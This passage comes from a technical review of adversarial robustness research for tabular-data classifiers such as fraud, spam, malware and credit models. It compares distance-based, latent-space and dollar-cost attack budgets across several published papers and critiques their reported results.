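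The mask did much better on Windows malware, with 92.0% at a length of 6.7 and 95.8% at 25. It allowed changes only to the three groups of features that the byte-adding attacks affect, which worked better in this test than using how the features vary together. Erdemir and colleagues present the mask as the best case for expert knowledge, since it relies on knowing which attacks to expect.

The credit results are weaker evidence. The test used 155 records altered by LowProFool, so an advantage of 2.6 percentage points is about four records. The networks also predicted poorly, with 69.7% accuracy after standard training and 64% to 70% after adversarial training. Approving everyone would be about as accurate, since 70% of the applicants in the dataset are good risks. Part of the improvement against attacks could come from networks rejecting more applicants of every kind.

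Erdemir and colleagues also tried standard image attacks on the spam data, which has 31 features describing Twitter accounts. With training perturbations of average length 1, the uniform network caught 40.2% of the accounts altered by FGSM at ε = 0.5, and the Mahalanobis network caught 81.3%. Against DeepFool, they caught 53.2% and 88.8%, respectively. This is surprising because uniform training should prepare a network for uniform attacks.

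The Mahalanobis network may have done better because it trained on some longer changes. A uniform bound limits every change to the same length, but a Mahalanobis bound with the same average length lets some records change by more. Erdemir and colleagues also trained a third network under both bounds at once, which ruled out these longer changes. At a training length of 0.3, the uniform network caught 30.5% of the accounts altered by PGD at ε = 0.5, the third network 47.9%, and the Mahalanobis network 61.8%. A little over half of the advantage remained, which suggests that the longer changes explain only part of it. But the third network trained on a smaller set of permitted changes than the uniform one, so it should not have resisted uniform attacks better if both had trained against the worst changes available. The details of training may therefore matter as much as the shape of the bound.

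### What the certificates cover

A robustness certificate proves that no attack can succeed on a given record within a given set of permitted changes. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because a different attack might succeed. Erdemir and colleagues extended an existing method that replaces the network with a simpler linear problem and calculates a limit on the worst outcome. They applied the extended method to 1,000 spam accounts with ε = 0.3.

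| Training | Certified under the uniform bound | Certified under the Mahalanobis bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.7% | 80.2% |
| Mahalanobis, target class | 43.0% | 81.3% |

Erdemir and colleagues conclude that non-uniform bounds give better certificates, but the two columns cover different sets of changes, and a smaller set is easier to certify. The printed weights for the Pearson version are all at most 1, so its bound permits every change that the uniform bound does and more. It should be harder to certify, yet the certified share for the uniform network rises from 34.7% to 76.8%. Erdemir and colleagues presumably scaled Ω or ε in their experiments in a way that the formula omits.

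Comparing networks within each column avoids this problem. Mahalanobis training gains 8 points in one column and 1 point in the other. It also does better under a second method, which adds random noise to the record and takes the network's most common output. With this method, Mahalanobis training raises the certified share from 51.0% to 61.8% with ordinary noise, and from 66.5% to 90.1% with noise that follows the target class's covariance.

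### Measuring how conspicuous attacks are

He and colleagues used the same distance to judge attacks after the fact. They turned four of their seven properties of an unnoticed change into measures:

- Proximity is the L2 or L-infinity distance from the original.
- Sparsity is the number of changed features.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance between the original and altered records.
- Sensitivity adds up the changes to numerical features after dividing each by its standard deviation.

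They ran five attacks against logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a small neural network. The five datasets were Adult, German Credit, COMPAS (predictions of reoffending), Diabetes and Breast Cancer. FGSM and PGD had an L-infinity budget of 0.3. DeepFool, LowProFool and C&W had no preset budget. C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest successful change. They ran LowProFool only on Diabetes and Breast Cancer, which have no categorical features.

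The neural network on the Diabetes data gives a clean comparison, because all five attacks succeeded about equally often.

| Attack | Success rate | L2 length | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.7% | 0.79 | 0.146 | 1.75 |
| PGD | 72.7% | 0.80 | 0.149 | 1.77 |
| C&W | 71.9% | 0.21 | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| DeepFool | 72.7% | 0.29 | 0.056 | 0.57 |
| LowProFool | 72.7% | 0.60 | 0.113 | 1.19 |

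The deviation figures are useful only for comparing attacks on the same data. If the eight columns run from 0 to 1, the printed formula cannot give less than 0.55 for FGSM's changes, so the published values must include further scaling.

He and colleagues conclude that the bounded attacks, FGSM and PGD, are more conspicuous than C&W and DeepFool. The evidence for C&W is fairly consistent. Its deviation was lower than that of both bounded attacks in nine of ten combinations of dataset and model, leaving out the linear support vector classifier, on which C&W rarely succeeded. However, some of C&W's averages include many failed attempts, which tend to involve smaller changes. On Adult, for example, it fooled the neural network only 45% of the time, compared with about 85% for FGSM and PGD.

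The conclusion is less certain for DeepFool, because its deviation was higher than that of both bounded attacks in 7 of 15 combinations. On Adult with the neural network, it was 0.286, compared with 0.078 for FGSM. Changes to categories may explain some of this difference. DeepFool changed the person's race in 10% of these records and marital status in 17%, while FGSM and PGD never changed either, as expected with a budget of 0.3 on one-hot columns.

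The bounded attacks also look worse because they use their whole budget. Their largest change averaged 0.3 on every dataset, even where a smaller one would have worked, while C&W's averaged 0.14 on the Diabetes network. He et al. acknowledge that choosing a suitable budget for each dataset is difficult. A fairer test would find the smallest ε at which PGD succeeds on each record and compare those changes with C&W's.

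An attack that is less conspicuous than others can still make obvious changes. In one Diabetes record, C&W raised the patient's body mass index from 29.7 to 46.0 and glucose from 74 to 137, and DeepFool raised them to 59.9 and 192. Every attack also changed nearly all the features in the two purely numerical datasets.

### Attacking a compressed version of the record

The Mahalanobis distance accounts only for linear relationships. If loans last either 36 or 60 months, it treats 48 months as close to average, although no such loan exists. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* tries to learn more complicated patterns with a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The first compresses a record into a latent code of 8 or 16 numbers, and the second rebuilds a record from the code. Training encourages the codes to follow a bell curve.

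The attack compresses a record to a code z, adds a change δ to the code, and rebuilds the record. It adjusts δ by gradient descent to minimise

λ · max(score of the true class − highest other score, 0) + ‖δ‖²

The first term is zero once the model scores a wrong class above the correct one, and the second keeps the code close to the original. The rebuilt record uses the most probable category for each categorical feature, so a small change in the code can switch "rent" to "mortgage" without producing an impossible mixture of the two.

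To measure how well the records blend in, the paper calculates the Mahalanobis distance of each altered code from the average training code, and calls the record an outlier if the distance exceeds a threshold. It then defines

in-distribution success rate = attack success rate × (1 − outlier rate)

The results below are for a standard neural network.

| Dataset | PGD: success / outliers / in-distribution success | Latent attack: success / outliers / in-distribution success |
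|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% / 78.2% / 20.8% | 51.0% / 16.5% / 42.6% |
| Phishing | 96.8% / 100% / 0% | 98.0% / 17.8% / 80.6% |
| German Credit | 89.5% / 21.3% / 70.4% | 9.4% / 0% / 9.4% |
| Electricity prices | 62.6% / 0% / 62.6% | 80.2% / 3.0% / 77.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 85.4% / 0.5% / 85.0% | 90.8% / 5.5% / 85.8% |
| Forest cover | 95.0% / 100% / 0% | 88.7% / 36.1% / 56.7% |

The latent attack does better on five datasets, though only by a tiny margin on handwritten digits. It does badly on German Credit, where 1,000 records were too few to train the autoencoder well. Even without an attack, the autoencoder gets about 26% of a record's categories wrong when it compresses and rebuilds the record. An altered record can therefore differ from the original in ways that the size of δ does not measure.

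The comparison favours the latent attack, because the outlier test uses the same autoencoder that generates the attack's records. A test with an independent detector would be more convincing. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that success and outlier status are unrelated. If half the attacks succeed and half the records are outliers, the formula gives 25%, but the true share of successful, ordinary-looking records could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Counting those records directly would remove the uncertainty.

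The printed threshold rule also needs checking, because it compares the distance with a value meant for the squared distance. For a 16-number code, this sets the cut-off at 26.3 instead of 5.1, so the rule would miss many moderately unusual records.

PGD's budget is ambiguous as well. The paper describes ε = 0.5 as half of each feature's range, but also says that numerical features are scaled by their standard deviations, which would make the budget much tighter for a skewed feature such as income.

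### Unusual records can be cheap

The main objection to all these distances is that how unusual a record is may not reflect how hard it is to produce. One of the Windows attacks that Erdemir and colleagues tested adds a section to a file and fills it with 10,000 copies of the same value. This takes almost no effort and can give the file a very odd mix of bytes, yet with one choice of value it got 168 of 1,000 malicious files past the standard network. A loan applicant who actually raises their income from 20,000 to 50,000 dollars moves by only half a standard deviation and ends up near the median, but may need years to do it. A budget based on the data's spread could exclude the added section and allow the increase in income.

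Supporters of these distances can reply that unusual records are easier to detect, as He and colleagues argue. The on-manifold paper also says that records which break the data's statistical patterns would be detectable as anomalies. If a lender screens applications for such anomalies, an easy but unusual change may gain the attacker nothing.

The reply depends on the defender checking for anomalies. The padded files succeeded because the network classified them without a separate anomaly check. A threshold that flags the most unusual 5% of genuine records would send 500 of 10,000 honest applicants to manual review, and a lender that relaxes it to save work lets more unusual altered records through. If the lender does screen records, its own threshold should set the budget. The threshold should apply to the altered record rather than to the size of the change, because an applicant who starts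 near the threshold has less room to move away from the average than one who starts in the middle.

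## Budgets stated as the attacker's cost

A loan applicant can choose a 60-month term by ticking a box, but may have to pay a forger for payslips that show a higher income. The distances described so far depend on the data or on what people might notice, so they can miss this difference in cost. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the distance with the price of each change. Their attacker may make any possible change to a record as long as the total cost stays within a budget of ε dollars.

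### Why count money?

Their first premise is that imperceptibility is ill-defined for features such as the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. In their example, a fraud detector uses these two features, and a fraudster starts with 200 dollars sent from an Android phone. It is unclear whether a change to 201 dollars is imperceptible, and even less clear whether a switch from Android to iPhone is. A norm assigns a number to both changes, but the number doesn't measure whether anyone would notice them.

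The second premise is that imperceptibility may be irrelevant even where it can be defined. A fraudster who raises the transaction amount from 200 to 2,000 dollars and still gets past the detector makes ten times as much money, even though the change is obvious. A budget that allows only subtle changes would leave this attack out of the test.

This premise is most convincing when no person reviews the record. When people do review it, Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the attack's value by the expected loss from being noticed. For example, if a $2,000 fraud has a 10% chance of failing because someone notices it, the attacker should value it at $1,800.

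Their third premise is that expense is what limits an attacker, who will make a cheap change whatever its geometric size but not one they can't afford. A later paper, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023), cites two studies of practitioners to support the view that monetary costs are important.

The 2022 paper also drops the usual requirement that an attack leave the record's true class unchanged. This is harmless for fraud, because a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whichever phone sends it. It is harder to accept for credit, because an applicant who pays for a real change in their circumstances may become more likely to repay. An evaluator who sets budgets in money still has to decide which changes count as deception.

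Researchers in this field used costs before they used norms. Kireev and colleagues trace the use of costs to Lowd and Meek in 2005 and Barreno and colleagues in 2006, whose attacker looks for the lowest-cost record that evades a classifier. Lowd and Meek defined cost as a weighted sum of the absolute changes to the features. Researchers largely abandoned this approach after 2013, when the discovery of adversarial images shifted their attention to norms. Kireev and colleagues return to costs but keep the newer form of the problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss within a fixed budget, so they can reuse PGD and adversarial training.

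### The cost of a change and the value of a record

The cost c(x, x′) is the price of turning record x into record x′, and it is zero only if nothing changes. Kireev and colleagues assume that it adds up over features:

c(x, x′) = Σ c_i(x_i, x′_i)

The cost can be defined differently for each feature and can depend on the direction of the change. For example, opening a credit account may cost more than closing one, whereas a norm assigns both changes the same size. For a categorical feature, the 2023 paper stores the costs in a matrix with one entry for each pair of categories. Anyone can get a new Gmail address, but one email provider in the paper's example no longer accepts new users, so switching to that provider has an infinite cost.

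A single budget for all records still ignores how much each one is worth to the attacker. A fraudster might spend 100 dollars to disguise a 2,000-dollar transaction but not a 50-dollar one. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the utility of a successful attack as its gain g minus its cost, and assume that the attacker proceeds only if the utility is at least some margin τ. If the attack can't change the gain, this is the same as giving each record its own budget:

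c(x, x′) ≤ ε(x) = g(x) − τ

A cost-bounded adversary has one fixed budget ε for all records, while a utility-bounded adversary has a separate budget for each record, based on what that record is worth. For example, a fraudster who wants a profit of at least 50 dollars can spend up to 150 dollars on a 200-dollar transaction and up to 1,950 dollars on a 2,000-dollar one, and won't attempt a 40-dollar one.

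### Prices inside a gradient attack

A gradient attack moves through fractional values, so it needs prices for them too. For a one-hot feature, Kireev and colleagues charge

(price of the cheapest category change) · ½‖Δ‖₁

where ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the feature's columns. A full switch changes two columns by 1 each, so half the sum is 1 and the attacker pays the full price once. Moving halfway costs half as much. Charging the cheapest price ensures that the formula never overcharges, so every record that the attacker can really afford stays within the budget. However, if switching from "rent" to "other" costs 100 dollars and switching to "own" costs 1,500, the formula charges 100 for both.

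A numerical feature has one price per unit for raising it and another for lowering it:

c⁺ · (amount of increase) + c⁻ · (amount of decrease)

Some prices that aren't constant per unit also fit this form after the feature is re-encoded. In their model of credit scores, an applicant pays someone with a perfect score of 1 to share a credit account, which moves the applicant's score s halfway to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. Each deal halves 1 − s, so reaching a score of s′ takes log₂((1 − s)/(1 − s′)) deals, and the price per unit is constant if the attack uses log₂(1 − s) instead of s.

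The total cost is now a weighted L1 norm, Σ w_i|δ_i|, where w_i is the price per unit in the direction of the change δ_i. To find the best step for a small budget, write g_i for the feature's gradient entry. The rise in the loss is about

Σ g_i·δ_i = Σ (g_i/w_i)·(w_i·δ_i) ≤ ε · max |g_i|/w_i

The attacker spends w_i·|δ_i| on feature i, and |g_i|/w_i is how much the loss rises per dollar spent. To first order, the attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest |g_i|/w_i. A weighted L1 step therefore changes only one feature unless there is a tie, whereas an L-infinity step changes every feature with a nonzero gradient and an L2 step divides the budget among them.

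The PGD version used by Kireev and colleagues doesn't take this step. It moves along the ordinary gradient, and the prices affect the result only through the projection. When a proposed change costs too much, the nearest affordable one is

δ*_i = sign(δ_i) · max(|δ_i| − λ·w_i, 0)

where λ is the number that makes the cost equal the budget. Suppose the proposed change is (3, 1), the prices are (2, 1) and the budget is 4:

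1. The proposed change costs 2·3 + 1·1 = 7, which is 3 too much.
2. Raising λ by one unit lowers the first change by 2 and the second by 1, which saves 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The attack therefore needs λ = 3/5 = 0.6.
3. The new changes are 3 − 0.6·2 = 1.8 and 1 − 0.6·1 = 0.4, which cost 3.6 + 0.4 = 4.

With a budget of 1, the same calculation would give λ = 1.2 and make the second change negative. The projection sets that change to zero and recalculates λ from the first feature alone, which gives (0.5, 0). Tight budgets therefore tend to produce attacks that change few features. The printed algorithm omits the absolute value for decreases and the factor of one half for categories, so anyone reusing it has to restore both.

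This projection enforces the budget but not the one-hot format. If a category change costs 10 cents and the budget is 10 dollars, the permitted region includes a point where one column has risen by 100 and another has fallen by 100. Adversarial training then fits the network to records that can't exist. The 2023 paper fixes this with an attack, Cat-PGD, that alternates between two projections until the record satisfies both limits. One makes each categorical feature a valid mixture, with no negative entries and a sum of 1, and the other enforces the cost limit. Cat-PGD also uses each category's own cost instead of the cheapest one. Kireev and colleagues report that the earlier method performed significantly worse.

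### What 1,000 dollars buys the loan applicant

For the invented loan application, the table compares a budget of 1,000 dollars with an L2 budget of 0.5 after min-max scaling and one-hot encoding. The prices are also invented.

| Change made alone | Price | Within 1,000 dollars | Within L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise stated income | 2 cents per extra dollar | up to 50,000 dollars | up to 500,000 dollars |
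| Open accounts | 100 dollars each | up to 10 | up to 20 |
| Close accounts | 25 dollars each | all 10 | all 10 |
| Loan term from 36 to 60 months | 10 cents | yes | no |
| Rent to mortgage | 800 dollars | yes | no |
| Rent to own | 1,500 dollars | no | no |

The cost budget allows only a tenth of the income change that the L2 budget does, but it permits two changes that the L2 budget rules out. The applicant could also combine changes, for example by switching the term, changing home ownership to "mortgage", and spending the remaining 199.90 dollars on 9,995 dollars of extra income.

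The budgets also differ in how they combine changes. If the applicant spends half of the 1,000 dollars on income, the other half pays for 5 of the 10 possible accounts. Under the L2 budget, an attack that makes half of the permitted income change can still add 17 of the 20 possible accounts, because the L2 norm squares each change and half of the permitted change uses only a quarter of the squared budget.

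Outliers don't affect the prices. The clerk's typing error raised the L2 limit on extra income tenfold, but the limit under a 1,000-dollar budget would stay at 50,000.

Suppose the loss gradient is again 3 per scaled unit of income and 4 per scaled unit of accounts, or 0.000003 per dollar of income and 0.1 per account. Each dollar the attacker spends raises the loss by 0.00015 if spent on changing income and by 0.001 if spent on opening accounts. The best linear step is therefore to open ten accounts and leave income unchanged.

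Now suppose switching the loan term would raise the loss by 0.2. At a price of 10 cents, that is a rise of 2 per dollar, far more than either alternative. The attacker can buy the switch only once, but the linear formula would allocate the whole 1,000 dollars to it and move a column that runs from 0 to 1 by 10,000. With a cap on each feature, the best plan is to buy the change with the highest return per dollar first, up to its cap, and then move to the next.

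### Attacks on bots, payments and loans

Kireev and colleagues tested the approach on three datasets, with a different source of prices for each.

| Dataset | Records | The attacker wants to | Examples of prices | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 3,400 accounts | pass off a bot as a person | 2.5 cents for likes per tweet, 2 dollars for the number of tweets | number of followers |
| IEEECIS | 600,000 card payments | pass off fraud as legitimate | 10 cents for the device, 20 cents for the email domain, 20 dollars for the card type | amount of the payment |
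| HomeCredit | 300,000 loan applicants | get a loan approved | 10 cents for the hour of application, 10 dollars for a phone number, 1,000 dollars for education | amount of the loan |

The Twitter, payment card and phone prices came from darknet markets. The others are mostly rough guesses about effort. Kireev and colleagues call the scenarios hypothetical and say they chose some figures, such as $10,000 for each credit-sharing deal, as examples.

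Their main attack, Universal Greedy, uses no gradients. It tries every possible change to a single feature, measures how far each one moves the model's score in the desired direction per dollar, and keeps the best. It repeats this on the changed record until the model's decision flips or no affordable change remains. Numerical features can take only values on a preset grid. The attack needs the model's scores but not its internals, so it also works on decision trees. The table gives its success rates, averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet.

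| Dataset | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Budget equal to the record's gain | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS | 45.3% (10 dollars) | 56.6% (30 dollars) | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| TwitterBot | 80.2% (1,000 dollars) | 85.4% (10,000 dollars) | 21.6% | 87.0% |

On TwitterBot, an attacker with a budget of $1,000 per bot could disguise 80% of the bots, but only 22% if they spent no more than each bot was worth. A fixed budget would therefore greatly overstate the threat from an attacker seeking a profit. The size of the gap depends on valuing each follower at $1, which is a convenient assumption, not a market price.

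On IEEECIS, budgets of 1, 3 and 10 dollars permit exactly the same changes, because the two cheap changes cost 30 cents and all three possible changes together cost 20.30 dollars. A budget of 30 dollars permits all three, so removing the limit should make no difference, yet the reported success rate rises from 56.6% to 68.2%. The 68.2% probably reflects something other than the budget, because the unlimited success rate is 56.0% with a wider search that keeps 10 candidates at each step and 56.5% with one that keeps 100.

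The attack's success rate also varied widely between models. On IEEECIS, it succeeded on nearly every record against TabNet, with an average profit of $125 per success. Its success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62% accurate before the attack.

Kireev and colleagues compared Universal Greedy with a gradient attack by running their weighted L1 version of PGD against TabNet for 100 and 1,000 steps. Universal Greedy succeeded more often and at lower cost. Its successful attacks cost on average 3% more than the cheapest possible ones, found by exhaustive search. Across all three models, the average excess was 80% and the median was zero, and a few attacks cost over 100 times the minimum.

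This is good evidence for greedy search on IEEECIS, but weaker evidence against gradient attacks in general. The attacker can change only three features on IEEECIS, all categorical, so a direct search has few options to try and a gradient method has to round its fractional categories. The PGD version also lacked the later correction for impossible one-hot values. Kireev and colleagues say the results on TwitterBot were equivalent, which would be more persuasive because TwitterBot's features are numerical, but they don't report the figures.

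### Training against the wrong attacker

Universal Greedy is too slow for adversarial training, so Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet against their PGD version. They trained some networks against a cost-bounded attacker and others against a utility-bounded one. They also included a baseline network that couldn't see any feature the attacker could change, which made it immune to these attacks but less accurate. A defence that is less accurate than this baseline isn't worth using. The conference version of *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* reports each network's accuracy on unaltered records.

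| Dataset | No defence | Cost-bounded training | Utility-bounded training | Changeable features hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS | 77% | 73% at ε = 1, 69% at 10, 66% at 30 | 75% at τ = 500, 70% at 100, 68% at 0 | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit | 68% | 68% at ε = 10, 67% at 1,000, 63% at 4,000 | 68% at τ = 1,000,000, 61% at 600,000, 57% at 300,000 | 55.6% |

The defence generally worked when the defender had trained against the kind of attacker it faced. Cost-bounded attackers had substantial success only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. On IEEECIS, utility-bounded attackers succeeded only if they accepted a lower profit than the defender had assumed.

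The loose relaxation also reduced accuracy on IEEECIS. Training with ε = 10 instead of ε = 1 lowered it by four percentage points, although real attackers can make exactly the same changes with either budget. In the relaxed version, 10 dollars also buys half of a 20-dollar card change and allows more extreme one-hot values, so the network was trained to resist changes that no attacker could make.

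The main finding is that cost-bounded training gave little protection on HomeCredit against attackers it wasn't designed for, who adjusted their spending to the size of the loan. The attacker's average profit even rose against some networks, including the one trained with ε = 4,000. Utility-bounded training helped against both kinds of attacker on both datasets.

The amounts involved help to explain this. An attacker who wants a $600,000 loan and a profit of at least $300,000 can spend up to $300,000 on the attack, while the strongest cost-bounded defence assumed a budget of $4,000. Cost-bounded training also protects small loans as much as large ones. Utility-bounded training with a margin of $1,000,000 alters only applications for loans above that amount. Kireev and colleagues report that it reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy.

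However, average profit can rise even when a defence helps, because Kireev and colleagues average only over successful attacks. Suppose an attacker can make 100 dollars from one record and 900 from another, for an average of 500. If a defence stops the first attack, the average rises to 900 although the total falls from 1,000 to 900. Averaging over all attempted records would avoid this problem. The finding that cost-bounded training helped little on HomeCredit is therefore better supported than the claim that it can weaken protection.

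Utility-bounded training also assumes that attackers can't change the gain. In another test on IEEECIS, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker raise the amount of a payment at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added. The trained networks still did better than an undefended one, but training for a stricter margin no longer reliably gave more protection.

### Cost categories for decision trees

Setting a dollar price for every feature takes a lot of work. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) ask experts only to sort each feature's increases and decreases separately into four cost categories: negligible, low, medium and high. Each category limits how far a feature can move. In a model they call M6, for example, a feature can move by 0.09 of its maximum in a negligible-cost direction, 0.06 in a low-cost direction, and 0.03 in a medium-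 or high-cost direction.

Chen and colleagues applied their cost categories to 25 features of spam links on Twitter. Spammers can easily add redirects to a chain of links, but reducing the geographic distance the chain covers would require more expensive servers in particular places. Posting more tweets costs little money, but they rate it as medium cost because it makes the account look suspicious, so their categories combine expense with the risk of detection.

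Decision trees provide no useful gradient, so the method uses the limits while it builds each tree. Each split in a tree sorts records by whether a feature is above or below a threshold. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm finds the training records close enough for an attacker to push across it. It assigns each of these records to whichever side makes the split worse, then chooses the threshold that gives the best split under these worst-case assignments.

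An exact solver tested the models by searching for the lowest-cost successful attack on each record, where cost is a weighted sum of the changes. The table gives the average cost for one set of weights, in which a medium-cost or high-cost change counts three times as much as a negligible-cost one.

| Model | Accuracy | Legitimate links flagged as spam | Average cost to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.009 |
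| Earlier method, L-infinity 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.070 |
| Earlier method, L-infinity 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.109 |
| Earlier method, L-infinity 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.133 |
| M6, cost categories | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.090 |

M6 beats the first L-infinity model on all three measures, and evading it costs the attacker ten times as much as evading the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues' headline figure of 10.6 times is for another model, M2, under the set of weights that matches M2's own limits. Under all four sets of weights, the two looser L-infinity models cost more to evade than any of the 19 models trained with cost categories, but they flag more legitimate links. Cost categories therefore improve the trade-off between robustness and accuracy rather than giving the greatest robustness.

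Part of M6's advantage may also come from the training algorithm. The L-infinity models used an earlier algorithm by other researchers, and Chen and colleagues had already shown that, on other datasets, their own algorithm does better with the same L-infinity bound. Running their algorithm with a uniform bound on the spam data would have isolated the effect of the cost categories.

These limits apply to each feature separately, whereas a dollar budget caps the total, so during training the attacker can move every feature to its limit at once. Kireev and colleagues object that separate limits can't represent the total cost of an attack. Chen and colleagues' evaluation adds up the changes, but in relative units, so a tenfold increase in cost doesn't translate directly into money.

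### Can a defender know the prices?

Ben-Tov and colleagues object that setting prices by hand requires domain knowledge and that the prices don't carry over to other domains. Knowing the price of a stolen payment card doesn't help anyone price a change to a malware file. CaFA therefore uses the size and number of changes as an automatic substitute. Kireev and colleagues reply that choosing ε for a norm also requires domain knowledge. It does, but a norm needs only one number, while a cost model needs at least one per changeable feature. Chen and colleagues' cost categories are a compromise, since an expert may be able to rank two changes without pricing either.

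A norm is easy to compute on any table, but the result may not be meaningful. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, notes that the assumptions behind norm-based image benchmarks don't transfer directly to fraud detection, because the features have operational meanings.

Prices also change. If the 20-dollar payment card in the IEEECIS experiment fell to 9 dollars, an attacker with 10 dollars could afford all three changes, and the success rate would rise from about 45% to 57% with the same models and data. A published result therefore needs a dated list of prices so that others can repeat the attack with updated prices.

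Kireev and colleagues mainly reply that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. Suppose forged payslips cost 2 cents per dollar of extra income, but the lender assumes 1 cent. With a budget of 1,000 dollars, the lender then tests attacks that add as much as 100,000 dollars of income, although a real attacker could afford only 50,000. A model that withstands all of these attacks also withstands the ones a real attacker could afford.

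The logic is sound, but halving every price has the same effect as doubling the budget, and large budgets lower accuracy. On IEEECIS, training with a budget of 30 dollars produced a less accurate network than hiding the changeable features. A lower bound on prices also overstates how often real attackers would succeed, which matters if a bank uses the result to estimate its losses.

The reply also depends on the model withstanding the larger set, which adversarial training doesn't guarantee. In one family of models trained by Chen and colleagues, assuming a stronger attacker during training made the models easier to evade. When the limit for negligible-cost changes was raised from 0.08 to 0.32, with the other limits in proportion, the average cost of evasion fell from 0.099 to 0.034.

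Adding up the prices of separate changes can also give a total that is higher than the attacker's real cost, and so not a lower bound. The HomeCredit experiment sets a price of 1,000 dollars each for changing education, family status and whether the applicant has children. A forger might supply papers for all three for less than 3,000 dollars, so the sum would be too high even if each price were a correct minimum. Similarly, a fraudster who buys software to disguise a phone can use it for thousands of payments. The defender therefore needs a lower bound on the cost of making all the changes together in the cheapest way, with one-off expenses spread over all the records the attacker plans to alter.

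## How the choice of budget changes reported attack strength

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues measured how much ε matters by repeating their main attack, CAA, on 20 networks at L2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 5. CAA first runs CAPGD, the gradient attack, then runs the slower MoEvA2 search on the records where CAPGD failed. MoEvA2 recombines and mutates a population of altered copies of a record, favouring copies that fool the network, stay close to the original and obey the constraints. CAA normally runs this search for 100 rounds, called generations.

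The 20 networks use five designs (TabTransformer, RLN, VIME, STG and TabNet) and four datasets. CAA attacks only the class that someone would want misclassified: phishing addresses, bad loans, botnet traffic, and intensive-care patients who died. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for 11 of the networks. The "No attack" column gives each network's ordinary accuracy on that class.

| Dataset | Network | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
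|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 31.5 | 8.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Phishing | TabNet | 93.4 | 21.9 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Phishing | STG | 93.3 | 81.4 | 58.0 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Loans | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Loans | STG | 66.4 | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| Botnet | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 86.5 |
| Botnet | RLN | 97.8 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
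| Botnet | VIME | 95.1 | 56.1 | 40.8 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Intensive care | RLN | 77.5 | 69.8 | 60.9 | 41.5 | 2.2 |
| Intensive care | VIME | 72.3 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 27.8 | 8.4 |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7 | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

On the phishing data, STG loses 12 percentage points to the attack with a budget of 0.25 and 77 with a budget of 1.

Comparisons between datasets also change with the budget. Averaged over all five designs, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 is 48% on the phishing data and 20% on the loans, so the phishing detectors look more than twice as robust. At a budget of 1 the averages are 7.5% and 8.3%, and at 5 they are 0.9% and 11.7%.

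### Rankings that depend on ε

On the intensive-care data, RLN beats VIME by 60.9% to 50.3% at a budget of 0.5 but loses by 2.2% to 8.4% at a budget of 5. RLN ranks second of the five designs at each of the three smaller budgets and last at 5.

Rankings can reverse because networks differ in how far each record is from being misclassified. Let m(x) be the length of the shortest valid change that makes the network misclassify record x. The true robust accuracy at a budget of ε is then

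r(ε) = share of records with m(x) > ε

Suppose an attack must change half of the records by 0.1 and the other half by 2 to make network A misclassify them, but must change every record by 0.6 to fool network B. At ε = 0.5, A has a robust accuracy of 50% and B has 100%. At ε = 1, A still has 50% but B has 0%, so which network is more robust depends on the budget.

A published reversal can also occur because the attack missed some adversarial records, which can make the measured robust accuracy higher than r(ε). In the intensive-care results, TabNet's robust accuracy rises from 1.9% to 5.2% between budgets of 1 and 5, so the attack missed some adversarial records at 5. It may have missed some for VIME too, so the 8.4% is weak evidence that VIME is more robust than RLN at that budget.

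The reversal on the phishing data is more convincing. TabNet is less robust than TabTransformer at ε = 0.25 (21.9% against 31.5%) and more robust at ε = 0.5 (11.0% against 8.9%). Both budgets are moderate, and both networks' results keep falling as ε grows. The gap at 0.5 is small but larger than the variation between random runs of the attack.

### When a larger budget makes the attack look weaker

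On the loan data, STG's measured robust accuracy rises from 38.5% to 48.9% when the budget grows from 1 to 5, and TabTransformer's rises from 2.2% to 7.1%. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because any adversarial example within a budget of 1 is also within a budget of 5.

The rise therefore comes from a failure of the search. For STG, CAA fooled the network on 27.9% of the loan records at a budget of 1 but only 17.5% at a budget of 5, a drop of more than a third. At least 10.4% of the records therefore have an adversarial version that CAA found at the smaller budget and missed at the larger one. The true robust accuracy at 5 is at most 38.5%.

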